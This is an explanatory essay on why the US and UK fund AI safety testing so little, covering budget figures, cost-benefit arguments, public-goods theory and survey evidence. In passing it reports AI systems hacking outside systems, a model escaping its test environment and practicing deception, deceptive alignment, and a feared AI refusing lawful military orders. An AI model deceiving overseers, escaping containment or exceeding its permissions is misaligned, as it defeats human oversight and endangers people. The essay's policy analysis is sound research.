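# Why governments spend so little on AI safety: the political and economic explanations

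## What governments spend on AI safety, and what counts as small

Since 2023 several governments have funded public bodies to test advanced artificial intelligence for dangerous abilities and to research ways of keeping it under control. Part of this work concerns catastrophic AI risk, which is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse, accident or the system's own behavior. The United States spends between ten million and several tens of millions of dollars a year, depending on what one counts, and the United Kingdom spends about eighty million. Both sums are small compared with the billions of dollars the US government has pledged to promote AI in science alone, and with its defense budget of around a trillion dollars.

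People who study these budgets or lobby for them explain the low spending in different ways. Governments may doubt the danger, or see no enemy behind it. Perhaps no agency, industry or district depends on the money, or nobody can say what more money would achieve. Politicians may fear falling behind rival countries, and voters may not ask for prevention. Choosing among these explanations requires knowing how much governments spend, what they spend it on, and which comparisons make the amount look small.

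Here, an AI safety budget means public money for testing for, researching or preparing for severe harm from advanced AI. It excludes money for promoting AI or using it in government, though this definition is hard to apply.

### The American and British budget lines

The American center that tests advanced AI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. It was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name under which Congress funded it for 2026. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

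A congressional authorization permits a program and suggests a sum, but an appropriation provides the money. A 2018 House bill on NIST, printed in the Congressional Record, used the standard phrase "authorized to be appropriated" for about $1.2 billion, and passing it would not by itself have provided any money. The same is true of the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved 29 to 0 in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that lawmakers wanted to put CAISI into law and authorize funding for it. The vote is good evidence that members of both parties want the center to exist, but weak evidence of how much they will spend on it, because different committees decide that.

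The appropriation for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and President Trump signed it in January. The bill's text, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST about $1.85 billion, including $1.25 billion for research and services, but its paragraphs on NIST do not mention CAISI. An accompanying explanatory statement, which agencies must follow, divides the bill's large sums into smaller ones and specifies CAISI's funding. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for CAISI.

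The $55 million is therefore a minimum and the $10 million a maximum, so NIST could spend less than $10 million on CAISI and still comply. NIST's managers also cannot freely move money to the center from elsewhere in the agency, because Congress requires a spending plan within 45 days and an agency needs the committees' approval before it cuts or redirects money for any program they have listed.

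The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2025), published its research budgets to 2029/30 in October 2025. UK AISI receives £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. DSIT's stated total of £240 million covers only those four years. DSIT explains in a footnote that the money reflects activity "to maintain current operations". In cash terms, the budget falls by about 9 percent after the first year and then stays flat, so inflation will reduce what it can buy.

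UK AISI has the smallest of the nine budget lines in DSIT's table. The Met Office, the national weather service, has £327 million for 2026/27. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, grows from £184 million to £400 million over the period. DSIT warns that these figures are a guide, since it may move money between years and programs. The table covers only research and development.

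CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

### What a wider definition takes in

The American total changes a great deal with the boundary, as the fiscal 2026 figures show.

| What one counts | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
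| CAISI alone | up to $10 million |
| All NIST research and measurement on AI, including CAISI | at least $55 million |
| The same, plus the Bureau of Industry and Security | at least $290 million |

NIST's wider AI work has more than one purpose. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to raise the $55 million and the $10 million. They argued that better measurement of AI protects the public and keeps American companies competitive. The same laboratory work can do both, so the spending can't be divided by purpose.

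It is also hard to say how much of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) budget counts as AI safety spending. BIS enforces export controls, including those on the chips that companies use to train AI, and Congress gave it $235 million for 2026. Keeping chips from a rival might reduce the danger from advanced AI, or it might only preserve a commercial and military lead. BIS also polices many goods that have nothing to do with AI, and Congress doesn't set aside a share of its budget for chips. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $414.2 million for BIS in the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill. Under the widest definition, which counts the whole budget, AI safety spending would rise by $179 million even if the government did no additional testing of AI models.

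Not even all of CAISI's own work clearly fits the definition. The bill that the House Science Committee (2026) approved in June would have the center evaluate AI systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and look for security flaws and "malign foreign activity". It also mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which are clearly catastrophic risks, but assessing a competitor's model may have more to do with knowing who is ahead than with preventing a catastrophe.

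University funding is even harder to sort. The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, announced $20 million in grants for AI safety research in 2023. That is twice CAISI's yearly ceiling, though grants usually run for several years. NIST's research account also contains $405 million in earmarks, which are funds that members of Congress direct to specific local projects. The list in the Congressional Record (2026) includes at least a dozen projects with AI in their titles, worth about $15.3 million in total. They include $2.1 million for Arkansas State University to apply AI to steel manufacturing, $1.98 million for a cancer center's work on early detection, and $1 million for a robotics training center in San Diego. A search of the budget for "artificial intelligence" would find more money for these projects than for CAISI, but almost none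 of the projects' funding concerns severe harm.

The largest unknown is defense. The Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill has $203 billion for research, development and testing, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Some of that money surely goes to making military AI reliable, and intelligence agencies may study dangerous AI in secret programs. As an illustration, not an estimate, if one dollar in a thousand went to AI safety, the sum would be $203 million, nearly four times NIST's whole AI line. Making a drone's software dependable is also different from preventing a loss of human control. Still, because the defense share is unknown, the familiar claim of "tens of millions" holds only for visible, civilian spending.

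### Small beside what

AI safety spending looks smallest next to defense spending. The Senate bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. At that rate, $10 million lasts a little under five minutes. Almost every civilian program looks tiny on that scale, so the ratio doesn't show what the right AI safety budget would be, but it does show that the country can afford a larger one.

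Spending on AI promotion is a closer comparison, because it involves the same technology and often the same officials. In July 2026 the administration pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), while overall federal research funding was set to decline. That is 500 times CAISI's ceiling, but a pledge is not an appropriation. A fairer comparison is within the 2026 spending law, in which Congress gave $30 million to a pilot program that provides researchers with computing power and data for AI, three times what it allowed CAISI. These ratios show priorities, but not whether the safety budget is too small, since promotion could simply cost more.

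Calling a budget too small requires an estimate of what the spending would be worth. Carl Shulman, an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, provide one in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024). They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to judge rules on road safety and pollution, and they give future generations no special weight. Many earlier arguments for spending heavily against catastrophe came from longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future and stressed the enormous number of people who might never live. Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices today for minute reductions in the risk of extinction, and that no democracy would accept those sacrifices.

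"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. If the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 percent. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is 1.85 percent per decade. The paper defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion, so each American's risk of dying in one is at least five-ninths of 1.85 percent. After subtracting those who would die of something else first, the risk is about 1 percent per decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

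Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage point. For a population of 330 million, that reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. They convert these lives to dollars using the value of a statistical life, which agencies derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At the Transportation Department's lowest figure, $7 million, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting for ten years at 7 percent a year, the highest rate that federal guidance prescribes. About 80 percent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, which alone exceeds the cost.

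Those inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. If the calculation also uses the Transportation Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, or about $1 billion a year for a decade, and most of the rest is for pandemic defenses. That $1 billion is a hundred times CAISI's funding ceiling and about eighteen times the funding floor for all of NIST's AI work. On the cautious values above, spending $10 billion over a decade would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one chance in 65,000.

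The argument is weakest at the link between dollars and risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about the whole package, and the pandemic measures can be justified without it. COVID-19 cost the United States perhaps $16 trillion, and pandemics on that scale come about once a century, so cutting the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. There is no such record for AI, and they call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. Someone who puts the danger at a thousandth of Ord's figure can consistently reject the $10 billion, since even eliminating so small a risk would not be worth that much. Others may accept the danger but doubt that money reduces it, an uncertainty the economist Charles Jones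 includes in his own spending model.

Since the Reagan administration, presidents have ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. Congress faces no equivalent requirement when it appropriates money, so a budget can fail a cost-benefit test by a wide margin for years without anyone having to defend it.

### Why one country's spending protects others

The calculation above leaves out most of the people the spending would protect, since about 96 percent of the lives at stake in a global catastrophe are outside the United States. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. Everyone enjoys it whether or not they pay, so each party is tempted to leave the cost to others. If British researchers find and publish a reliable way to detect that a model can help design a pathogen, every government and company can use the method for free. If their work prevents a pandemic,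 people in every country benefit.

Shulman and Thornley describe a hypothetical measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. On their cautious figures, it is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not fund it alone. If a group of countries split the cost, each would gain more than it paid. Without an agreement, the measure goes unfunded, even though the world as a whole would gain from it.

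The same problem exists within each country. Nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but a person who campaigns for one bears much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley add that politicians and regulators have little incentive to address the issue while the public knows little about it.

The public-goods account is the standard economic explanation for low spending on shared dangers, and it must be partly right. But national defense is also a public good within a country, and it receives a trillion dollars, because a government can tax everyone its army protects. AI safety is harder to fund because it also benefits people in other countries, whom the government can't tax. If Shulman and Thornley are right, though, this can't explain the whole American shortfall. The benefits of their package exceed its cost even when only American lives are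 counted, so a purely selfish United States would still spend far more than it does. How far the benefits spread also depends on policy. By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which leaves other countries less to use.

### Three tests for an explanation

A good explanation should account for why spending is low, and why it differs between AI and other dangers and between countries. It should also fit what happens to spending as governments learn more and the public pays more attention.

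The low level of spending does little to show which explanation is right, because all of them predict it. We would expect a small budget from doubt about the danger, the lack of an enemy, the lack of an organized group that depends on the money, uncertainty about what the money would buy, fear of rivals, or indifferent voters. The $10 million at CAISI is therefore not evidence for any one of these explanations over the others, though people who already believe one will find the figure convincing.

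Differences in spending are more informative. On the public-goods account, the United States should be more willing to pay for AI safety than the United Kingdom, because it has about five times as many people and so captures about five times as much of the benefit from a safer technology. Instead, it allots its testing center about one-eighth as much as the United Kingdom allots its own. Something other than free riding must explain this difference, though free riding may still explain why both countries spend little compared with what the world stands to lose. Comparing dangers can also test an explanation. If governments spend generously to guard against a hazard that has no enemy behind it, the lack of an enemy cannot be enough to keep a budget small.

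Changes in spending over time can help distinguish explanations that otherwise agree. If doubt among officials keeps the budget small, spending should rise when they become convinced. If the obstacle is the lack of a constituency for AI safety, spending might hardly change even if officials become convinced. Because budgets lag behind events, the dates of the figures matter. DSIT published its flat £60 million in October 2025, and American appropriators settled the $10 million by the first days of January 2026. Both figures predate most of what happened in AI during 2026, so they are a fair baseline for measuring any response to it.

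## The view that governments doubt the danger or leave the cost to companies

The simplest explanations for small AI safety budgets concern what officials believe. Some think a catastrophe is unlikely and so see no reason to pay to prevent one. Others may take the danger seriously but expect the companies that create it to bear the cost.

### The case for doubt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and a doctoral candidate at Princeton, set out the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread slowly because companies must first build products and reorganize their work around them. They also expect people to stay in control because organizations hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable in lesser ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips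 from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with real power. A cleverer system might behave well during testing and turn harmful later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals.

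Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced system does vast harm by acting against its developers' intent. They call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then settled the question with more measurements. A 10 percent estimate for nuclear war within a decade isn't speculative in this sense, because no one can learn from observations today how future crises will unfold.

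Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has no past cases or precise model to estimate from, so the estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Their argument challenges Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case, which rests on Toby Ord's estimate of the danger. They had already made it in July 2024, according to *At a glance*, a dated list of their essays.

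Still, officials would have to doubt the danger a great deal to justify present spending. If Ord's figure is a thousand times too high, AI has about one chance in 100,000 of causing a catastrophe in any decade. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, spending $100 million a year on CAISI would then pay for itself if it removed about 15 percent of that risk, and the current ceiling of $10 million would do so if it removed about 1.5 percent. An official that sceptical could reasonably think today's budget is about right, but one who thought Ord's figure only ten times too high would struggle to defend it.

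Narayanan and Kapoor want more public funding of research on AI's risks, including how criminals and other attackers actually use the technology. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, interprets them as saying that new AI safety laws would be premature. That fits their view that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Funding research does not limit freedom in that way. Their definition of a speculative risk also gives people who doubt the danger a reason to fund research, because research could settle the question.

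*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that restricting access to powerful models gains a few months at most, because freely downloadable models follow so closely behind. The paper would rather see investment in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Its proposals include using AI to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully. It calls the government's record on such measures "underwhelming" and blames the government's weak capacity to act. Resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict companies. These measures make sense even to people who doubt that AI will escape human control, so that doubt cannot explain why the government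 has neglected them.

Events in 2026 gave evidence to both the sceptics and their critics. In August Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The next month the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' prediction that organizations will not trust a system until it has proved reliable. But OpenAI had also just halted a new model's rollout over safety concerns, much as the sceptics would expect. By November the philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), was warning fellow sceptics that they could not dismiss predictions of imminent superintelligence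 as the talk of charlatans.

### What officials believe

The evidence on Congress is thin. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an undated blog post, used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for every member's public statements on AI, and a second model to score them. About 20 of the 535 members appeared to take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. About a third of those worried mainly about losing a race to China. The search found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members.

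The author checked many of the quotations and some of the scores but warns that the scores are noisy. Public statements are also a poor guide to private belief. A member who says nothing about the danger may have considered and dismissed it, or may never have thought about it. The difference matters because a politician who hasn't thought about the danger has no settled opinion for new evidence to overturn.

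Members of Congress who do worry about AI often have other harms in mind. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Min, describes a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026. One member feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked about pornographic images of real people. A third worried that an AI system might stop the American military from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral, which is nearly the opposite of the usual fear about dangerous AI. The discussion also turned to existential questions, but general unease about AI could lead to spending on many things besides preventing catastrophe.

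National security specialists express much more concern about catastrophe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 current and former practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would personally accept. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes that level as the risk they would tolerate in continuing to pursue global AI leadership. In the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a participant in a discussion of the results says 70 percent thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development.

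The main finding doesn't show how large the respondents think the risk is. A respondent who would tolerate a one-in-a-million risk and estimates the danger at one in a million counts toward the majority. The respondents also don't represent officials in general. According to the institute's summary of *AI and the Future of National Security*, 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and only 17 percent had experience in or for Congress. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

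Even so, the survey suggests that disbelief doesn't fully explain the low spending. A third of respondents had worked in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House budget office, and nearly half had worked in the Defense Department. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write that reaching the right conclusion has been "insufficient to galvanize progress" in the institutions that need to act. However, many respondents have left government, and few of those who remain are likely to control a budget.

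The evidence from Congress is similarly limited. *What Washington Says About AGI* quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, on a bill that would require AGI to align with human values and obey the law. The bill would regulate developers and wouldn't obviously need a large budget. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, calls for investment in understanding and controlling AI systems. But 20 members are too few to pass an appropriation, so the small budget doesn't show that members who believe in the danger are unwilling to fund safety work.

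If the danger is speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, research should eventually change minds. Yet they also predict that experts will keep disagreeing, because the two camps see AI so differently. If a model hacks an outside system, one expert may see a fault that engineers can fix, while another sees an early loss of control. Officials who have never joined either camp are probably easier to persuade. After a run of safety failures in 2026, the White House issued an executive order in June, agreed a pact with companies in September and set up a task force in October. Official inattention, at least, can end within months, though the first measures relied heavily on the companies themselves.

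### How governments make companies pay

A government can make an industry pay for its own oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, had a budget of about $944 million in fiscal 2025. Congress appropriates the money, but federal law requires the commission to recover nearly all of it, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. Fees cover more than four-fifths of the total. Applicants pay for the hours that staff spend on their cases, at a standard rate of $318 an hour in fiscal 2025. Developers of advanced reactors paid $148 after Congress ordered a discount. Each operating power reactor also owes an annual fee of more than $5 million.

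A regulator can therefore be large and well staffed even if its net cost to taxpayers is low. This doesn't explain the low AI figures, because the United States requires no federal license to release an AI model and so has no applicants to charge. If the six companies that signed the September pact each paid the annual fee for one reactor, they would raise about $30 million a year, three times CAISI's ceiling. Fees could easily solve the money problem, but Congress would first have to create a regulator with the power to charge them.

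The administration has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. Trump's June order told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The leading companies agreed to the framework at the White House in early August, but the government did not release the text (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). If NSA staff examine the models, some of the cost may be in classified budgets, which the visible total leaves out.

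On September 29, Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promises strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the results. Some companies were already doing parts of this. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but its text says only that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the pact "a start".

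The Accord is good evidence that the administration wants developers to bear the cost, but it doesn't show how much they will spend. None of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues list sets a minimum level of spending or requires a company to disclose what it spends. Earlier company pledges are hard to compare with public budgets. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible within a year. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined philanthropists in announcing a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety researchers, which is about equal to CAISI's present ceiling for one year.

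Companies surely spend far more than that themselves, though much of the work also improves their products. Narayanan and Kapoor note that training models to avoid harmful or biased answers has been important in selling them. Other safety costs never appear in a budget. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model at all, which could cost a company more in lost sales than any government spends on testing.

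### Whether companies can replace public testing

A company has good reason to pay to prevent ordinary product failures, because customers leave and courts award damages. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that this incentive works better in transportation, where people can usually trace a crash to its cause, than in social media, where the harm is hard to attribute. It works worst for catastrophes, because the company could not pay for the damage. OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and COVID-19 may have cost the United States more than eleven times as much. Even strict liability would therefore give a company too little reason to prevent a disaster on that scale.

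An outside auditor can correct some of a company's bias, but the company still hires the auditor. An auditor working for OpenAI or Google also has no reason to examine foreign adversaries' models, which CAISI would do under the House bill. Some tests of whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons require secret information that few private firms hold. The specialists whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. OpenAI also seems to think that companies can't do all the testing themselves. According to ABC News, it asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

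The same report cites car safety, where the government regulates manufacturers and also spends public money on testing their cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets standards, crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. Regulating the car industry has created a need for public testing.

Rules can have some effect without many public staff, because companies may comply to protect their reputations and courts or private auditors can do some of the enforcement. But thirty days of access to a model are of little use unless somebody can test it in that time. CAISI had no permanent director in November, after one was hired and fired within days in April and his replacement resigned a few months later. The administration had not said how it would monitor compliance with the Accord. The Super Intelligence Force was given the task of carrying out the Accord. The Associated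 Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump placed the force under Clayton, his director of national intelligence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders create their own body to set safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already pay for a self-regulatory body of that kind, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency with thousands of employees, supervises it.

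## The view that the threat lacks an enemy

Officials who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe may still struggle to raise money to prevent one, because part of the danger involves no enemy. On this view, people and governments prepare readily for attacks and neglect accidents, even when accidents kill more people. The explanation covers only some catastrophic AI risks, such as a model that escapes its developers' control, which is not an enemy in the ordinary sense, though it might behave like one. It does not cover a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen. If the explanation is right, governments should fund work against hostile people and states more readily than work on accidents, and budgets should grow when officials present AI as a security problem.

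### Why an attacker might matter

In *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), an essay reprinted on his blog, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people are calm about global warming because the human brain evolved to react to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks. Somebody intends the harm, it offends our moral feelings, it is near, and it develops fast enough for us to notice. Americans worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which killed at least a quarter of a million people. Gilbert thought that fighting climate change would be the nation's top priority if a brutal dictator had caused it.

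His essay gives examples but no data. Because terrorism and global warming differ on all four features, comparing them can't show how much the attacker matters. AI falls somewhere between the two, because it changes quickly and a model that deceives its developers can look like someone with intentions.

Governments have a more rational reason to treat attackers differently from natural hazards. An attacker looks for weak points, so leaving one undefended makes an attack more likely, whereas being unprepared doesn't make an earthquake more likely. Generals can also count an enemy's missiles and ask for money to match them. An AI system that worked around its safeguards would resemble an attacker more than an earthquake, so this reasoning supports paying for protection against it.

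The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave less weight to the enemy in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007). He argued that Americans weigh costs and benefits by intuition, and that several habits distort their judgment. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and they focus on a terrible outcome while ignoring how unlikely it is. They also discount the distant future and respond to outrage. Of these habits, only the response to outrage requires someone to blame, and that can be a careless company as well as an enemy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, all of these habits favored action on terrorism over action on climate change.

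Sunstein concluded that Americans would support major steps on climate change only if the steps seemed cheap, or if new information, perhaps from a striking incident, showed that Americans had much to gain fairly soon. CAISI's funding ceiling is about three cents per American per year, so government testing of AI already meets the first condition. His account therefore explains resistance to costly limits on AI better than it explains a small testing budget.

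### What Americans want the government to spend on

Jeffrey Friedman's *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2019) compares 100 dangers instead of two. Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth, surveyed 3,000 American adults online in the summer of 2017. His list included all 69 risks that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, and rarer or hypothetical ones such as asteroid collisions and artificial intelligence. Each respondent chose between random pairs of risks 60 times. Some questions asked which risk had killed more Americans in the past year, which was more unfair to the people it harmed, or which the federal government had more responsibility for reducing. The main question asked which risk the government should spend more money on. A risk's score on each question is the share of its comparisons in which respondents chose it.

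Respondents knew roughly which risks were deadliest. They picked the right one 72 percent of the time, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. But their beliefs about harm only weakly predicted where they wanted money spent. With the other ratings held equal, a risk that won 10 percentage points more of its comparisons on unfairness won about 4 points more on spending. The same increase on government responsibility went with about 3.5 points more on spending, and on harm with about 1 point more, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The damage a risk could do in a disastrous year also had no clear effect in this analysis, although it did in a second one that allowed for differences between respondents.

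The ranks of a few risks show the pattern, with 1 as the highest of the 100.

| Risk | Spending priority | Harm | Unfairness to victims | Government responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 58 | 2 | 2 |
| Biological terrorism | 14 | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| Warfare | 24 | 68 | 19 | 7 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 88 | 15 | 19 |
| Artificial intelligence | 88 | 95 | 93 | 69 |

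The rest of the list fits the enemy explanation less well than terrorism does. Cancer and heart disease took the top two places, air pollution came sixth, and warfare came well below all three. Friedman also found that violent risks as a group got no extra support once he had accounted for the other ratings. He concludes that Americans' priorities mostly reflect their values, particularly their views about which victims deserve protection and what the government's job is.

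Having an enemy may still matter, because an attacker may be the reason people call a death unfair. Friedman asked another 500 people to explain their choices. They cited victims' lack of control over their exposure for 34 percent of the comparisons on unfairness, deliberate harm for 19 percent, and foreign actors for 8 percent. Most of the 100 risks are diseases or accidents, so deliberate harm couldn't have been a reason for many of the pairs. The 19 percent therefore probably understates how much deliberate harm matters when there is an attacker.

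Comparing similar dangers gives a rough idea of how much an enemy matters. Respondents thought biological terrorism and pandemics were about equally harmful, yet they favored spending on biological terrorism in 68 percent of its comparisons and on pandemics in 59 percent. But they favored cyberattacks and infrastructure collapse equally, at 67 percent each, although only cyberattacks always have an attacker. An enemy seems to increase public support for spending on a danger, but not always, and by less than Gilbert's essay would suggest.

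AI's low rank probably had little to do with the lack of an enemy. Respondents ranked it 97th for damage in a disastrous year, ahead of only nanotechnology, hernias and extraterrestrials. They also rated it one of the least unfair risks, but people are unlikely to see a risk as unfair to its victims if they don't expect any victims. The survey came five years before ChatGPT, so AI's position is out of date, but the pattern across the other risks is more likely to have lasted.

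Other surveys also suggest that having an enemy plays a modest role. *Appendix C* of a 2019 survey report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, lists how Americans rated 15 global risks. On average they thought natural disasters both more likely and more damaging than terrorist attacks. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* compared 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis with 150 other people. It found that the wish for action depended largely on worry, and worry on how probable people thought the harm was. In Friedman's main analysis, worry had no clear separate effect on spending priorities, but it strongly predicted them in the analysis that allowed for differences between respondents. If the link from probability to worry to the wish for action holds for AI, persuading people that a catastrophe is likely would raise budgets more than finding somebody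 to blame for it.

The evidence from actual federal spending is also mixed. Friedman puts health care at 30 percent of the federal budget in fiscal 2016 and national security at 24 percent. But much of the health money goes to treating people who are already ill, so it is weaker evidence about willingness to pay for prevention.

### Messages about AI

An experiment could test the explanation directly. Researchers would tell one random group that terrorists might use AI to kill a million people, tell another that an AI system might kill as many through a malfunction, and ask both how much the government should spend on prevention. No published study appears to have done this. The closest studies compare dangers that differ in more than whether an enemy is involved. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, reports how 400 American voters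 and 120 experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 AI scenarios, including misuse and accidents.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Job loss has no enemy in the usual sense, so a danger can evidently get attention without one. The messages about jobs and children also described nearer and more familiar harms, which may matter more than who causes them.

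In July and August 2026 the opinion research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions to messages. Its report, *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describing an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and practiced deception, then turning to future catastrophes, and finally making the case for government action. Among the catastrophes, it puts people who use AI to do harm or gain control over others before AI acting alone. This order may mean that listeners accept human villains more readily than hostile machines, though the OpenAI incident, which comes before both, had no human attacker, and focus groups are too small to measure such differences.

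Listeners may also come to see an AI system as the culprit. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines whether describing AI in human terms changes whom people hold responsible for a harm, and whether they expect humans to lose control. If it does, AI risk could have the villain that Gilbert thought climate change lacked, though people who blame an AI system won't necessarily support paying for safety testing.

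### Chip smuggling and model testing in one bill

American spending bills allow a comparison based on money instead of opinions. BIS, the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, has obvious adversaries in the smugglers who move chips into China and the buyers there. *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a statement by Chris MacKenzie for the advocacy group ARI, reports that BIS received $235 million for fiscal 2026, a 25 percent increase. The same law allowed CAISI up to $10 million.

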